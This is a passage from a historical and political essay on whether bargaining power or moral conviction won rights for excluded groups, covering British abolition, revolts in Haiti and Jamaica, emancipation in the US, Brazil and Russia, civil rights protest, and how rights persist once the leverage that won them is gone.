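Workers lose leverage when employers can replace them cheaply. Petach's *Assessing the Political Aspects of Full Employment* (2024) compared American states from 1993 to 2023 and found that a one-percentage-point rise in the unemployment rate was followed by about 14 percent fewer work stoppages involving at least 1,000 workers. This fits the idea that people are less willing to strike when others want their jobs and new ones are hard to find, though strikes may also become rarer in a slump because employers have less production to lose.

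The law can make replacement easier too. In Mackay Radio (1938), the US Supreme Court allowed employers to keep the people they had hired to replace workers striking over pay. The strikers still had a legal right to stop work but might have no job to return to.

Divisions among workers help employers replace strikers. During the American steel strike of 1919, companies brought in tens of thousands of black workers, whom many unions had refused to admit. Blanc cites historians who think that the strikers of the 1930s did better partly because workers of different races and nationalities were more united by then. Even so, the Wagner Act left out farm workers and domestic servants, and so a large share of black workers in the South. The industrial unions had the leverage to obtain a law but not enough reason to hold out for one that covered everybody.

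Repression costs employers least when the state pays for it. A factory owner who has to hire his own guards may find it cheaper to settle, while one who can call on the National Guard passes the cost to taxpayers. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use "guns" as a term for means of coercion, including strikebreakers and measures that stop workers from leaving. Employers gain most from such measures when labour is valuable, so workers may have the least leverage when employers appear to need them most.

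Abundant labour removes the reason to coerce workers, but also the reason to bargain with them. Domar expected serfdom to end as population grew and land ran short, because wages would fall until a free labourer cost hardly more than a serf's keep, leaving landowners little to gain from owning people. On his account, the serfs would go free "provided they stay poor". They could leave their lord, but threatening to leave would gain them little because so many others wanted the same work.

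## The end of slavery and serfdom: revolt, profit and conviction

The end of slavery and serfdom needs separate explanations of why it happened, why it happened when it did, and who paid for it. Similarly, when a town bans lorries from its high street, parents may have persuaded the council that lorries are dangerous, a fatal accident may have determined the date, and hauliers may have won an exemption for night deliveries.

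Britain is the strongest case for the moral-insight account. The enslaved people of the West Indies had no votes and lived an ocean away from Parliament. Yet Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807, voted in 1833 to end slavery in the colonies, and for decades paid for naval patrols to stop other countries' slave ships. If Britain did this at a real cost and without being forced to, bargaining power does not explain it.

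### Was slavery already failing?

Eric Williams, a historian who later became the first prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, denied that abolition had a real cost. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), he argued that profits from slavery helped finance British industry, which later stopped depending on them. In his account, the sugar islands declined after the American colonies left the empire. Tariffs protecting their sugar kept prices high in Britain and annoyed manufacturers who wanted free trade. By 1807, and again by 1833, the planters were growing more sugar than they could sell. Williams gave the humanitarians some credit, but thought they succeeded because powerful people no longer needed slavery.

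The historian Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was thriving when Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape 1999), which draws partly on his figures, reports that British ships carried 52 percent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805 and that British colonies grew 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Both shares were rising. The West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21 percent in 1803–07. In the 35 years after 1807, sugar output in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while output in competing slave economies more than tripled.

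Slave owners also behaved as if they expected slavery to last. Ward (2022), in *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32*, found that infants and young children became considerably more likely to survive. These children would not be productive workers for several years, so he infers that owners were planning for the long term. Emancipation came much sooner than the owners had expected.

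Williams's argument is stronger for 1833 than for 1807. According to Hansard, when Edward Stanley, the colonial secretary, introduced the government's emancipation plan on 14 May 1833, he told the Commons that sugar imports exceeded British demand by a million hundredweight a year. Planters had to sell the surplus abroad, so the foreign price set the price at home and their protected market was worth nothing. This helps to explain why few MPs would defend the planters, but not why Parliament abolished slavery, since low prices would have forced some planters out of sugar without any new law.

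### What the campaign cost

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the whole effort against slavery and the slave trade cost Britain 1.78 percent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867. About 5,000 British people also died, mainly sailors who caught diseases off West Africa.

| Source of loss | Percent of national income per year |
|---|---|
| The slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55 |
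| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 |
| Carrying sugar | 0.23 |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Naval, diplomatic and legal work | 0.05 |

These items add up to 1.95 percent, slightly more than the published total, so "nearly 2 percent" is as precise as the estimate can be. The government's own spending, on compensation and on suppressing the trade, was only about 0.14 percent a year. Most of the rest is business that Britain gave up, and the size of that loss depends on what the ships, money and workers earned instead. If a Liverpool merchant moved from slaves to cotton at almost the same profit, the country lost little. But even if the total cost was much smaller, Kaufmann and Pape found no material gain to offset it. The naval bases in West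 Africa, for example, were of almost no use at the time except for suppressing the trade.

Some supporters of abolition knew that it would cost them money. In 1789, for example, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade although they expected to lose exports to Africa. After emancipation, the tariffs that protected free-grown colonial sugar cost British consumers at least £5 million a year. The public's conviction was strong enough to bear this considerable cost for eleven years, but not indefinitely. In 1846, Parliament began to equalise the duties, demand for slave-grown sugar from Brazil and Cuba rose, and slave exports from West Africa climbed to more than 78,000 a year.

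The naval patrols survived an attempt to withdraw them in 1850. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports research by Gwee and Tan, who studied the votes on ending the patrols and found that MPs supported the patrols mainly for ideological reasons. That is good evidence that MPs, their voters or both acted from conviction, since an MP with abolitionist principles may also have had abolitionist voters to please.

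### How conviction became law

Most Britons thought slavery immoral by the middle of the eighteenth century, but no significant group tried to end it before the 1780s. Kaufmann and Pape credit the change mostly to Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England. Many believed that God would punish the whole nation for slavery. They also resented the bishops and aristocrats who restricted their religious freedom, and saw the planters as part of the same corrupt establishment. Their motives were moral, but went beyond concern for Africans. Those who wanted to spare their country from God's anger acted partly from fear, though not fear of the slaves.

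Committed abolitionists held only about thirty seats in the Commons before 1807, so they needed allies. In 1791–92 they sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, a number equal to almost a fifth of adult men. Some Tories saw abolition as a way to seem responsive to the public without widening the vote. But the French Revolution delayed abolition by making conservatives fear revolt at home and oppose reform of any kind. Abolition bills failed repeatedly until 1805, and Parliament passed the ban once the danger of revolution had receded.

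The Reform Act of 1832 gave the abolitionists more power. Dissenters now made up about 21 percent of voters, and between 140 and 200 candidates who had pledged to support emancipation won seats. In May 1833 Parliament received 5,020 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters in Britain. Stanley told the Commons that the public's determination came from sincere religious feeling, and that "no Minister can venture to disregard it".

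The abolitionists therefore had leverage, and they used it for people who had no votes. They wanted emancipation out of conviction, and ministers agreed to it largely because abolitionists had power over elections. The case shows that an excluded group can gain rights through other people's leverage if enough of those people care, though it does not fit the simplest moral-insight account.

### Revolt in Haiti and Jamaica

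In August 1791 enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, began a revolt that the French authorities could not put down. Spain and Britain attacked the colony in 1793, and the French commissioners, who badly needed soldiers, declared the slaves free. The government in Paris extended abolition to all French colonies in February 1794. Revolutionary principles made this easier, but France had proclaimed the rights of man in 1789 and kept slavery in its colonies for more than four years afterwards.

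Napoleon sent armies to take control of Guadeloupe and Saint-Domingue in 1802. In Guadeloupe, his troops crushed the resistance and restored slavery, which lasted there until 1848. In Saint-Domingue, the former slaves were armed and able to defend their freedom. They and yellow fever destroyed the French army, and Haiti became independent in 1804.

Haiti's effect on Britain is less clear. The revolt showed Parliament what might happen in Britain's own colonies, but it also removed British planters' main competitor and so made their slaves more profitable.

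There is stronger evidence that the Jamaican rising of 1831–32 influenced Parliament. It began on 27 December 1831 in the north-west of the island, and many of its leaders were Baptist converts. The rebels damaged about a tenth of the island's sugar estates. Ward says that the militia and army took several weeks to suppress the rising, and puts the enslaved dead at about 500. The Understanding Slavery Initiative's *Bussa and Christmas Rebellions* puts them at around 900, and says that Parliament appointed a committee on abolition a week after the authorities hanged the rising's leader, Samuel Sharpe, in May 1832. Ward concludes that Parliament voted for abolition because of the rising and to prevent another.

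This probably gives the rising too much credit. It came just before the Reform Act and the election in which many candidates pledged support for emancipation. Colonial Office officials had also begun to urge emancipation in 1831, before the rising. According to *The Colonial Office and the Abolition of Slavery* (1971), they did so because the government had spent eight years asking planters to improve conditions and the planters would not cooperate. Stanley told MPs that the colonies had not adopted any of the eight bills that ministers sent them in 1826. Earlier risings, in Barbados in 1816 and Demerara in 1823, had not led to emancipation.

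The rising made delay look more dangerous. Stanley warned that news of Parliament's debates would reach the slaves whatever the government did. "You cannot recede," he said, "you cannot stand still." The planters' reaction also helped the abolitionists. White militias burned chapels and tried to court-martial two missionaries, which disgusted many British churchgoers. Viscount Howick, a minister at the Colonial Office, credited his final conversion to the missionary William Knibb's evidence to a Commons committee. But the claim that outrage at the missionaries' treatment was crucial comes from an admiring missionary memoir, according to Haigh (2020), which is a reason for some caution.

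The campaign in Britain also influenced events in Jamaica. Ward found no general worsening of conditions before the rising. He thinks it began largely because enslaved people heard that British campaigners were now demanding immediate freedom and believed it was theirs to take. The rising probably brought emancipation forward, but the British campaign had already made it likely.

### Flight and labour in the American Civil War

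Enslaved people in the United States gained a different kind of leverage when the Civil War began, because both armies needed their work. In *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935), the sociologist and historian W. E. B. Du Bois argued that they carried out a general strike. He estimated that about half a million of them left the plantations, stopped working for the Confederacy and offered their labour to the Union.

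The Union did not go to war to free enslaved people, and in July 1861 Congress declared that it had no intention of overthrowing slavery in the southern states. But two months earlier, three enslaved men who had been building Confederate defences had escaped to Fort Monroe in Virginia, where General Benjamin Butler refused to return them because their work was helping the enemy. Thousands more followed them to Union lines. In 1862 Congress barred the army from returning runaways, and in January 1863 President Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation declared freedom in the areas still in rebellion. About 180,000 black men served in the Union army, and Lincoln said he could not win without them.

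When someone fled, the Confederacy lost a worker and the Union often gained one. This was a very strong form of withdrawal leverage, since the owners' enemy was also offering the workers somewhere to go. As Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of coercion would suggest, it worked because people had a better alternative within reach. Where the Union army was far away, most enslaved people stayed on the plantations.

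"General strike" is inexact, because strikers usually intend to return to work if their employer meets their demands, whereas these people were leaving for good and no organisation coordinated them. But Du Bois's main point does not depend on the term. If enslaved people had stayed and worked, the Union would have had less reason to make emancipation a war aim, and might have accepted a peace that kept slavery.

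Their flight does not explain why the war started. Southern states seceded after the election of a president whose party opposed the spread of slavery. Northern conviction, mixed with the self-interest of white workers and farmers, therefore helped create the opportunity that enslaved people used to flee. The Thirteenth Amendment ended slavery throughout the country in December 1865, including in places the proclamation had not covered.

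### Mass flight in Brazil

Slavery in Brazil was shrinking well before enslaved people began to flee in large numbers. In 1850 Britain sent warships into Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and Brazil then enforced its ban on imports. A law of 1871 freed children born to enslaved mothers, although owners could keep them working until they were 21. The enslaved population fell from about 1.5 million in 1872 to about 700,000 in 1887. Slavery would eventually have ended even if nobody had run away, but it might have lasted decades longer.

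From 1886 thousands of enslaved people walked off the coffee plantations of São Paulo. Abolitionists hid them and helped many reach the port of Santos. In October 1887 army officers asked the regent, Princess Isabel, not to make soldiers hunt runaways. Once owners could no longer rely on the state to bring people back, many freed those who remained, often on condition that they stayed for the next harvests. When Parliament abolished slavery on 13 May 1888, it had already largely collapsed in São Paulo.

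The abolitionists' help and the officers' reluctance suggest that conviction mattered too. But abolitionists had been calling for an end to slavery for years, and the slaves' flight explains why Parliament acted in 1888. The planters also had replacements, because São Paulo was paying for Italian workers to immigrate. The slaves had enough leverage to make slavery unworkable, but not enough to get land or good wages after abolition.

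### Emancipation from above in Russia

Russia's serfs were still profitable to their owners in 1861. In 1856 Alexander II had warned Moscow's nobles that if the government did not abolish serfdom "from above", the serfs would eventually abolish it themselves. Like Earl Grey's speeches on reform, this warning was meant to persuade property owners. But the tsar's private reactions to reports from his committee on the peasants suggest that he did fear a revolution. Defeat in the Crimean War had made Russia look backward, and conscription during the war had set off unrest.

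A reform that answers the threat of revolt should reduce unrest. *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?* (Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen, 2015) tests this with 3,615 peasant disturbances in 45 provinces between 1851 and 1871, comparing serfs, whom the 1861 reform freed, with peasants on state land, who were already legally free. In 1861–62, former serfs' refusals to pay, work or accept the new terms rose by 720 percent, while state peasants' refusals did not rise. Theft and violence also increased among former serfs. The government sent more than 80 regiments to restore order, and after 1862 former serfs' refusals fell to slightly below their level before the reform.

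The data on disturbances come from a chronicle compiled by Soviet historians who wanted to document class struggle, and the tsarist government had asked for more frequent reports on peasants around the time of the reform. Either could have distorted the counts, so Finkel and colleagues repeated the test using only the archive that held most of the political police's records. They still found a sharp rise in disturbances, and only among former serfs.

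The terms of the reform explain most of the anger. Of 387 disturbances in 1861–62 that the chronicle linked to liberation, 350 were about those terms. Serfs became legally free at once, but they had to buy land they already considered theirs, and could do so only if the landowner agreed to sell. Landowners drew up the charters that set out who got which land, because the state had too few officials to do it. About half of the 73,195 charters in effect at the start of 1863 had no peasant signature. In a later book, Finkel and Gehlbach argue that weak states often have to rely on people with a stake in the old system to carry out its reform.

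The tsar may still have been sincere about his fear. A frightened ruler can make a concession that fails to calm people, especially if the nobles who carry it out take back part of what he promised. But these findings are a problem for models in which the elite gives up a known amount in a reform and gets peace in return.

Elsewhere, governments ended serfdom without much fear of peasant revolt. Finkel and colleagues point out that Prussian peasants were mostly obedient, and that the government freed them largely to improve its finances. In the Baltic provinces, Russia freed the serfs between 1816 and 1819 but gave them no land, so they went on working for their former lords as hired labourers.

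### Who paid for emancipation

The payments made when slavery or serfdom ended are a guide to who had bargaining power at the time.

| Place | What former owners received | What freed people paid or received |
|---|---|---|
| British colonies, 1833 | £20 million from taxpayers | Unpaid work as "apprentices" until 1838 |
| Haiti, 1825 | France demanded 150 million francs, later cut to 90 million | Haitians paid, in return for recognition |
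| Russia, 1861 | Payment from the state for land they sold | Land, repaid to the state over 49 years |
| United States, 1865 | Nothing, except in Washington, D.C. | No general grant of land |
| Brazil, 1888 | Nothing | No land or money |

By 1833, British slave owners had perhaps only 12 to 19 firm supporters in the Commons. They nevertheless got £20 million in compensation because most MPs still came from the upper classes and did not want to set a precedent for taking property without payment. The government expected to have to raise taxes by 4 percent for ten years to cover it. Most abolitionists objected that nobody could legitimately own another person, and working-class radicals objected to paying rich planters out of their taxes. These objections did not stop the payment, even though petitioners had the power to make Parliament end slavery.

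American slave owners lost almost all their bargaining power when they lost the Civil War. Freed people had helped to win it, but they did not control the peace settlement. President Andrew Johnson returned most of the land that the army had set aside for them, and southern states later took the vote from most black men. Brazilian landowners were still powerful when slavery ended there, but they received no compensation. Many of them stopped supporting the monarchy, which fell in November 1889.

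In Russia, a dispute within the elite improved the terms of emancipation for some former serfs. After Polish nobles rebelled in 1863, the government gave former serfs in nine western provinces more land and better terms for buying it. It had good reason to want the peasants on its side against rebellious landowners, whom it had little reason to protect.

Apprenticeship in the British colonies was supposed to last until 1840 but ended two years early. Former slaves no longer wanted to work under coercion, and owners treated them no better than before. British abolitionists organised another round of petitions, and one of their main arguments was that taxpayers had paid £20 million to end slavery and had not got what they paid for.

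## Whether moral conviction and pressure can be told apart

The pressure that ended British colonial slavery came largely from voters' convictions, so it makes little sense to ask whether pressure or conviction freed the slaves. The two can also combine in other ways. Pressure can make people think about a claim they had ignored, and conviction can hold a movement together and divide its opponents. When a government has to give something up, its beliefs can determine what it concedes.

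### Pressure that makes people think

John Newton, the English clergyman who wrote "Amazing Grace", became a devout Christian in 1748 and then captained slave ships. He condemned the trade in print in 1788, more than thirty years after his last voyage. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, which discusses a lecture by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, says he came to look back in horror once abolitionists had begun to seriously challenge the trade. He had seen the ships for himself, so he did not need new facts to change his mind.

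Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, takes up the idea that people can improve their moral principles by living under them and seeing how they work out. She thinks people are more likely to correct their biases if everyone affected helps set up these "experiments in living" and interpret the results. A slave owner who believes that his slaves are content has strong reasons to keep believing this, and nobody on his estate can safely tell him otherwise. A revolt costs him money, but it also gives him evidence that he is wrong.

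Peaceful pressure can work similarly. HistPhil (2023) describes how pamphlets, poems and petitions spread through Britain in the campaign's first years, along with a boycott of slave-grown sugar that crossed social and religious lines. Families deciding whether to put sugar in their tea had to take a view on slavery, which most had previously avoided.

Anderson extends the argument to the years after emancipation, when freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States contested the terms of their work. A planter who judged free labour by the sugar crop could call it a failure. Former slaves who left the estates to farm their own plots cared more about being able to decide how to spend their days. By insisting on this, they influenced what others understood freedom to mean.

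But people under pressure may just say what is expected of them. Someone who has learned something should still believe it after the pressure stops, and should apply it to cases where there is no pressure. Newton meets the first test fairly well, since he was an elderly clergyman with nothing to gain by confessing.

People can also learn the wrong things from pressure. Chenoweth and Cunningham (2023) report in *Guest Editors' introduction* that authoritarian and anti-egalitarian nonviolent campaigns are becoming more common. Anderson's requirement that everyone affected can take part is meant to guard against this kind of error, but excluded groups are, almost by definition, unable to take part on equal terms.

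### Conviction as a source of strength

People who stay at home can be denied the spoils of a revolt more easily than they can be denied rights that others have won. When black southerners won effective voting rights in 1965, those who had never marched got them too. A purely self-interested person would have let others take the beatings, so conviction helps explain why enough people marched.

Conviction among bystanders and officials matters as well. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth studied major resistance campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that 53 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of violent ones. They argue that nonviolent campaigns attract more people, and that soldiers and civil servants are more likely to change sides when their lives are not threatened. Violence against unarmed people also tends to turn the public against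 the government. Most participants in nonviolent campaigns have had no principled objection to violence, so the method can work for people who choose it for tactical reasons, as long as others are shocked to see them attacked.

These figures may overstate how well nonviolence works, because people may choose it where the government is already weak or reluctant to shoot. *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance* discusses Alexei Anisin's critique of the dataset and accepts that the comparison leaves out several factors. Nonviolent campaigns still succeed more often than violent ones, but their success rate fell from 52 to 34 percent in newer figures from Chenoweth, cited by Wilmot (2021). The rate for violent campaigns was 8 percent. The 628 campaigns that *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* counts between 1900 and 2019 all aimed to remove a government or win territorial independence,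 so they are only indirect evidence about campaigns for a particular right.

Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) comes closer to the question by studying black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In December 1962, about 5 percent of Americans named civil rights as the country's most important problem. By mid-1963, after police in Birmingham, Alabama, had turned dogs and fire hoses on marchers, 48 percent did. Wasow found that nonviolent protests helped predict front-page headlines and speeches in Congress about civil rights the next day. In counties near nonviolent protests, the vote for Democratic presidential candidates rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percent.

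Violence by protesters brought more coverage, but newspapers then wrote about disorder, even when the police held back. They still wrote about rights when the police attacked peaceful marchers. Wasow compared newspaper reports on 500 protests. Among reports that mentioned a store, the store was the target of a boycott or sit-in in about 46 percent of those on nonviolent protests, while the word "riot" appeared in about 77 percent of those on violent protests.

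To estimate the effect on votes, Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, when violent protests followed the murder of Martin Luther King. Rain kept some people off the streets for reasons unrelated to local politics. He estimates that the violence moved between 1.5 and 7.9 percent of white voters towards the Republicans. He then ran 10,000 simulations of that year's presidential election without the 137 violent protests, and the Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon in about 75 percent of them. This figure overstates the certainty of the result, because the simulations assume an effect of about two percentage points and vary it only slightly. His estimate of the effect on white voters also assumes that rain in April affected votes in November only through the protests.

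The economists Anderson, Charles and colleagues (2023), in *Civil Rights Protests and Election Outcomes*, point out that Wasow's result for nonviolent protest is only a correlation, since whatever led people in a county to protest may also have changed how the county voted. They studied the Poor People's Campaign of 1968, whose bus caravans stopped in 68 counties on the way to Washington and held almost entirely peaceful rallies. On average, the stops had no detectable effect on the next two congressional elections, but they reduced turnout and the Democratic vote in the South and may have helped the Democrats in the West.

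These findings weaken the claim that peaceful protest generally wins votes. They weaken Wasow's explanation less, because it gives most weight to peaceful protest that is met with repression. The caravans were rarely repressed, and they asked for help for the poor more than for legal equality. The southern result suggests that protest persuades people only if they are already partly inclined to agree.

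Riots may have won welfare spending rather than legal rights. Wasow cites research linking violent unrest to higher welfare spending in some conditions, and other research linking it to higher police spending. The welfare finding resembles Acemoglu and Robinson's prediction that people who can make frequent threats will get money. But Congress passed the main civil rights laws in 1964 and 1965, before most of the riots, so most rioters were asking for different things from a country that had already granted those rights.

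### Choosing among concessions

Suppose a hotel's cleaners threaten a strike that would cost the owner £50,000. She could settle by raising pay, guaranteeing hours or providing sick pay, each of which would cost her about £20,000. The threat explains why she settles, since without it she would have given them nothing. If she chooses sick pay because her brother once lost his job through illness, her sympathy explains which concession they get. Beliefs influence the outcome this much only when the options cost roughly the same.

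In 1954, in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the US Supreme Court ruled against racial segregation in public schools. It could instead have ordered states to make black schools equal, as earlier courts had done. South Carolina had introduced a sales tax in 1951 partly to improve its black schools and so keep the schools separate. Fear of unrest or embarrassment could have led the Court to insist on better buildings. The Court probably ruled against segregation partly because of the argument that separation itself harmed black children.

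Bell (1980), in *Brown v. Board of Education and the Interest-Convergence Dilemma*, gives a rival explanation. Derrick Bell, a Harvard law professor, proposed that black Americans make progress towards racial equality only when their interests converge with those of whites. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection will not by itself lead judges to order an effective remedy that threatens the status of middle- and upper-class whites. Black Americans had been challenging segregated schools in court for a century before *Brown*, and Bell thought three white interests explained why they succeeded in 1954:

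- The United States was competing with Communist countries for influence in the developing world, where news of segregation damaged its reputation.
- Black veterans had come home from the Second World War to discrimination and violence, and leaders may have feared that black Americans would turn towards communism.
- Some whites thought that the South could not industrialise profitably while it kept segregation.

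Bell's thesis differs slightly from the concession account because the excluded group needs no leverage. The Soviet Union made segregation a problem for American diplomats, and black Americans benefited. Bell accepted that some whites opposed segregation out of moral conviction, as some had opposed slavery, but he thought there were too few of them to bring about desegregation.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as an interest. Huq, a law professor at Chicago, concludes that Bell did not use the word to cover everything. If a white voter's wish to live in a just country is an interest, then Bell's thesis fits any reform. Bell came close to allowing this when he wrote that racial justice, "or its appearance", may sometimes be among the interests that judges consider important. Johnson, in *Trying to Save the White Man’s Soul*, argues that white Americans always have a spiritual and a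 democratic interest in equality. But a constant interest cannot explain why the Court acted in 1954 and not in 1934.

If we count only material and political interests, Bell makes a claim that we can test, and it does reasonably well. In 1974 the Court refused to let a judge combine Detroit's largely black school district with its white suburbs, in a case where integration would have affected middle-class families. However, in 1971 it had approved compulsory busing in Charlotte, North Carolina, which many white parents bitterly opposed. Judges had also changed in the meantime. All four of Nixon's appointees were in the five-to-four majority in the Detroit case, so their views on the law might explain the result without any change in white interests. (If Wasow is right about 1968, the riots helped to put those four judges on the Court.)

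### Groups with almost no leverage

If rights came only from bargaining power, young children, people with severe disabilities, prisoners and animals would have only protections that serve someone else. They do have some protection, though most of it is not a right in the sense used so far, because they cannot go to court themselves and depend on others to act for them. The question is whether the people who act for them were bargaining for their own ends.

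Moral conviction and pressure can partly be told apart in the case of children's working hours. In 1833 Parliament banned most textile mills from employing children under nine and limited those under 13 to 48 hours a week. Adult workers had campaigned for a ten-hour limit for everyone under 18, expecting that the mills would have to stop when the young people went home. Parliament instead gave younger children shorter hours, so that owners could employ them in shifts and keep the adults at work. The law therefore protected children rather than the adults who had supplied much of the pressure. Concern for children is probably part of the reason, though this was also the easiest way for Parliament to answer the campaign.

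Children will grow up to be workers, soldiers and voters, and most have parents who love them. Severely disabled people are a harder test, since many will never be economically useful to a government. In 1971 an association of parents sued Pennsylvania, which let schools turn away children with intellectual disabilities, and the state agreed to educate them. Congress found that a million disabled children were shut out of public schools entirely, and in 1975 it gave every disabled child a right to free and appropriate schooling. The parents had votes and lawyers, but they also used the reasoning in *Brown*, and no Cold War interest required anyone to teach their children. This looks like a principle spreading to a similar case, as we would expect if Americans had learned something from *Brown*. However, Congress has never paid the full share of the cost that it authorised.

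Depending on other people's beliefs is dangerous when those beliefs are bad. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld the compulsory sterilisation of people whom state governments judged "feeble-minded", and states sterilised more than 60,000 people over the century. Many supporters were reformers who sincerely thought they were improving society. The victims had no way to put pressure on the states to stop.

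Prisoners have a little leverage, because they can riot. In April 1990 prisoners at Strangeways in Manchester took over much of the jail and held out for 25 days. The official inquiry that followed recommended an end to "slopping out", in which prisoners without toilets used buckets in their cells, and prisons in England and Wales had officially stopped it by 1996. But after the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2005 that Britain's blanket ban on voting by convicted prisoners was unlawful, MPs voted 234 to 22 in 2011 to keep it. The government eventually let a small number on temporary release vote. MPs could accept that prisoners should not live in filth while believing that they had forfeited any say in government.

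Animals have the least leverage of all. *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017) draws lessons from abolition for campaigners against animal farming, but enslaved people could rebel, escape and testify, while animals have only human advocates. Those advocates persuaded Parliament to outlaw cruelty to cattle in 1822, 67 years before its first general law against cruelty to children, which suggests that neither usefulness nor future power determined the order. But the earlier law left farmers free to keep and kill their animals, while the later one let the state intervene between parent and child.

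Cost seems to limit how far moral conviction changes the treatment of animals. In 2018 about 63 percent of Californian voters supported minimum space requirements for hens, pigs and calves. In 2022 about 63 percent of Swiss voters rejected a ban on factory farming, which would also have applied to imported food. The two electorates differ in many ways, but the Swiss proposal would have required much more. People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, so the conviction that cruelty is wrong has had much less effect on farming than on bull-baiting. This pattern is close to Hume's view that creatures too weak to resist us can expect gentle treatment but not justice.

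So moral concern can win protection for people and animals that cannot bargain, but it has done so mostly where protecting them required little sacrifice or where voters cared about them. It has seldom given such groups a share in power. Prisoners could use that power, though the other three groups hardly could.

### What this implies about moral progress

A reform made out of self-interest can still be an improvement. Disraeli wanted credit for his party, but the working men he enfranchised could still vote. Whether their position improved depends on what the vote did for them and whether they were entitled to it.

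Causes matter more for predictions. Suppose ten groups have gained rights. If the powerful included all ten because they had thought harder about justice, we might expect them to include an eleventh that nobody needs. If eight of the ten had votes, labour or weapons to bargain with, only the other two provide much evidence about the eleventh. Two cases are a small sample, and the experience of disabled children and farm animals suggests a mixed forecast. This is a reason to doubt that progress will continue without anyone pushing for it, though it doesn't show that progress will stop.

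The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell are more hopeful. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), they argue that humans did not evolve to be permanently tribal. People develop a narrow morality when they face signs of danger from outsiders, such as disease, scarcity or violent competition. In safer and richer conditions, they can extend moral concern to strangers and even to animals. On this view, people may withdraw that concern if conditions worsen, or if a politician persuades them that outsiders are a threat.

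The history of abolition gives this idea some support, since fear of the French Revolution stalled the British campaign for years. But the idea is hard to separate from the simpler one that rich societies give more because giving costs them less. Comfort also can't be enough by itself, because prosperous societies kept slaves for centuries without any lasting movement to free them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Brown argues that persistent campaigning against slavery began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. He would expect several independent movements if abolition had been inevitable. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown traces the British movement to circumstances created by the American Revolution and its aftermath.

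One event is weak evidence, and the British campaign may have spread too fast for independent ones to develop elsewhere. Mass printing and industrial wealth were also new, and might have produced a similar movement somewhere else a generation later. But if Brown is right, even under favourable conditions the widening of moral concern depended on a small group choosing to campaign, which they might easily not have done.

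## How rights outlast the leverage that won them

People rarely keep the leverage that won them a right. Britain's army shrank from nearly four million men in 1918 to a few hundred thousand in the early 1920s, yet no government tried to take back the votes ex-soldiers had gained. If rights last only while the elite would lose more than it gained by revoking them, something kept those potential losses high after the soldiers went home, or made the elite unwilling to try.

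A retired factory worker can no longer strike to protect her pension. She may still receive it because her former colleagues would strike if it stopped, or because the directors think they owe it to her. In the first case, her pension would be at risk if the factory replaced those colleagues with machines, whereas in the second it no longer depends on leverage. Historians and economists have proposed at least six mechanisms that might keep a right in place, and most of them preserve leverage in a new form.

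### Votes that protect other rights

In 1901 Britain's highest court ruled, in a case brought by the Taff Vale railway company, that employers could sue a trade union for losses from a strike. This made strikes ruinous for unions. Parliament had given many working men the vote in 1867 and 1884, and union members turned to the new Labour Party, which won 29 seats in the 1906 election. The Liberal government dropped its own weaker bill in favour of Labour's, and Parliament protected union funds within the year. Working men thus used their votes to restore a right that they might not have saved by striking alone.

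People can protect their right to vote in the same way, by voting. After 1928 women were a majority of British voters, so any party proposing to disenfranchise them would first have had to face them at the polls.

*Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) explains why this protection may fail when landowners can spend money to offset their workers' votes. Suppose 100 landowners employ 10,000 workers, and laws that stop workers from moving would cost each worker £10 a year and gain each landowner £800. Each landowner then has 80 times as much reason as each worker to spend a pound on politics. In the model, only the landowners spend money on politics, while the workers rely on their votes and occasional protests.

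Now suppose the workers' votes give them an advantage that £5,000 of landowners' money would cancel. In the basic version of the model, each landowner then spends £50 more and the vote makes no difference to labour law. A somewhat stronger vote makes things worse for the workers, because the landowners have more to lose from democracy and spend even more to avoid it. But if the vote is strong enough, no single landowner's money can affect the result, so nobody starts spending and democracy becomes permanent. In some cases either outcome is possible, depending on whether each landowner expects the others to spend.

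Citizens may also keep the vote but lose most of its benefit. If a constitution is harder to overturn than a labour law, the elite may leave elections alone and control the laws. Acemoglu and Robinson call this "captured democracy". They think democracy does more for citizens when combined with other reforms, such as protecting voters from local violence, stopping traditional elites from taking over parties, or reducing what the elite could gain from control.

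The evidence that votes change policy is mixed. Acemoglu and Robinson list several cross-country studies that found democracy affects economic outcomes and others that found no systematic difference between democracies and dictatorships. Cases like Taff Vale show that votes can defend a right, but not how often they do.

Voters can remove a government without striking or rioting, so the vote is another form of leverage. But it works only if the government accepts the result.

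### Rules that show people when to resist

No outside authority can force a government to hold an election or leave office, so somebody inside the country has to be willing to resist. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats this resistance as a coordination problem, in which each person's best choice depends on what others will do. A ruler can often defeat one group but not two, and he can try to keep them from acting together.

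In this example with invented numbers, merchants and farmers each have an income of 10 a year, and the ruler takes 4 from the merchants. Each group that resists pays 1. If both resist, the ruler falls and the merchants get their money back. Otherwise, he keeps it. In each cell below, the merchants' income comes first.

| | Farmers resist | Farmers stay quiet |
|---|---|---|
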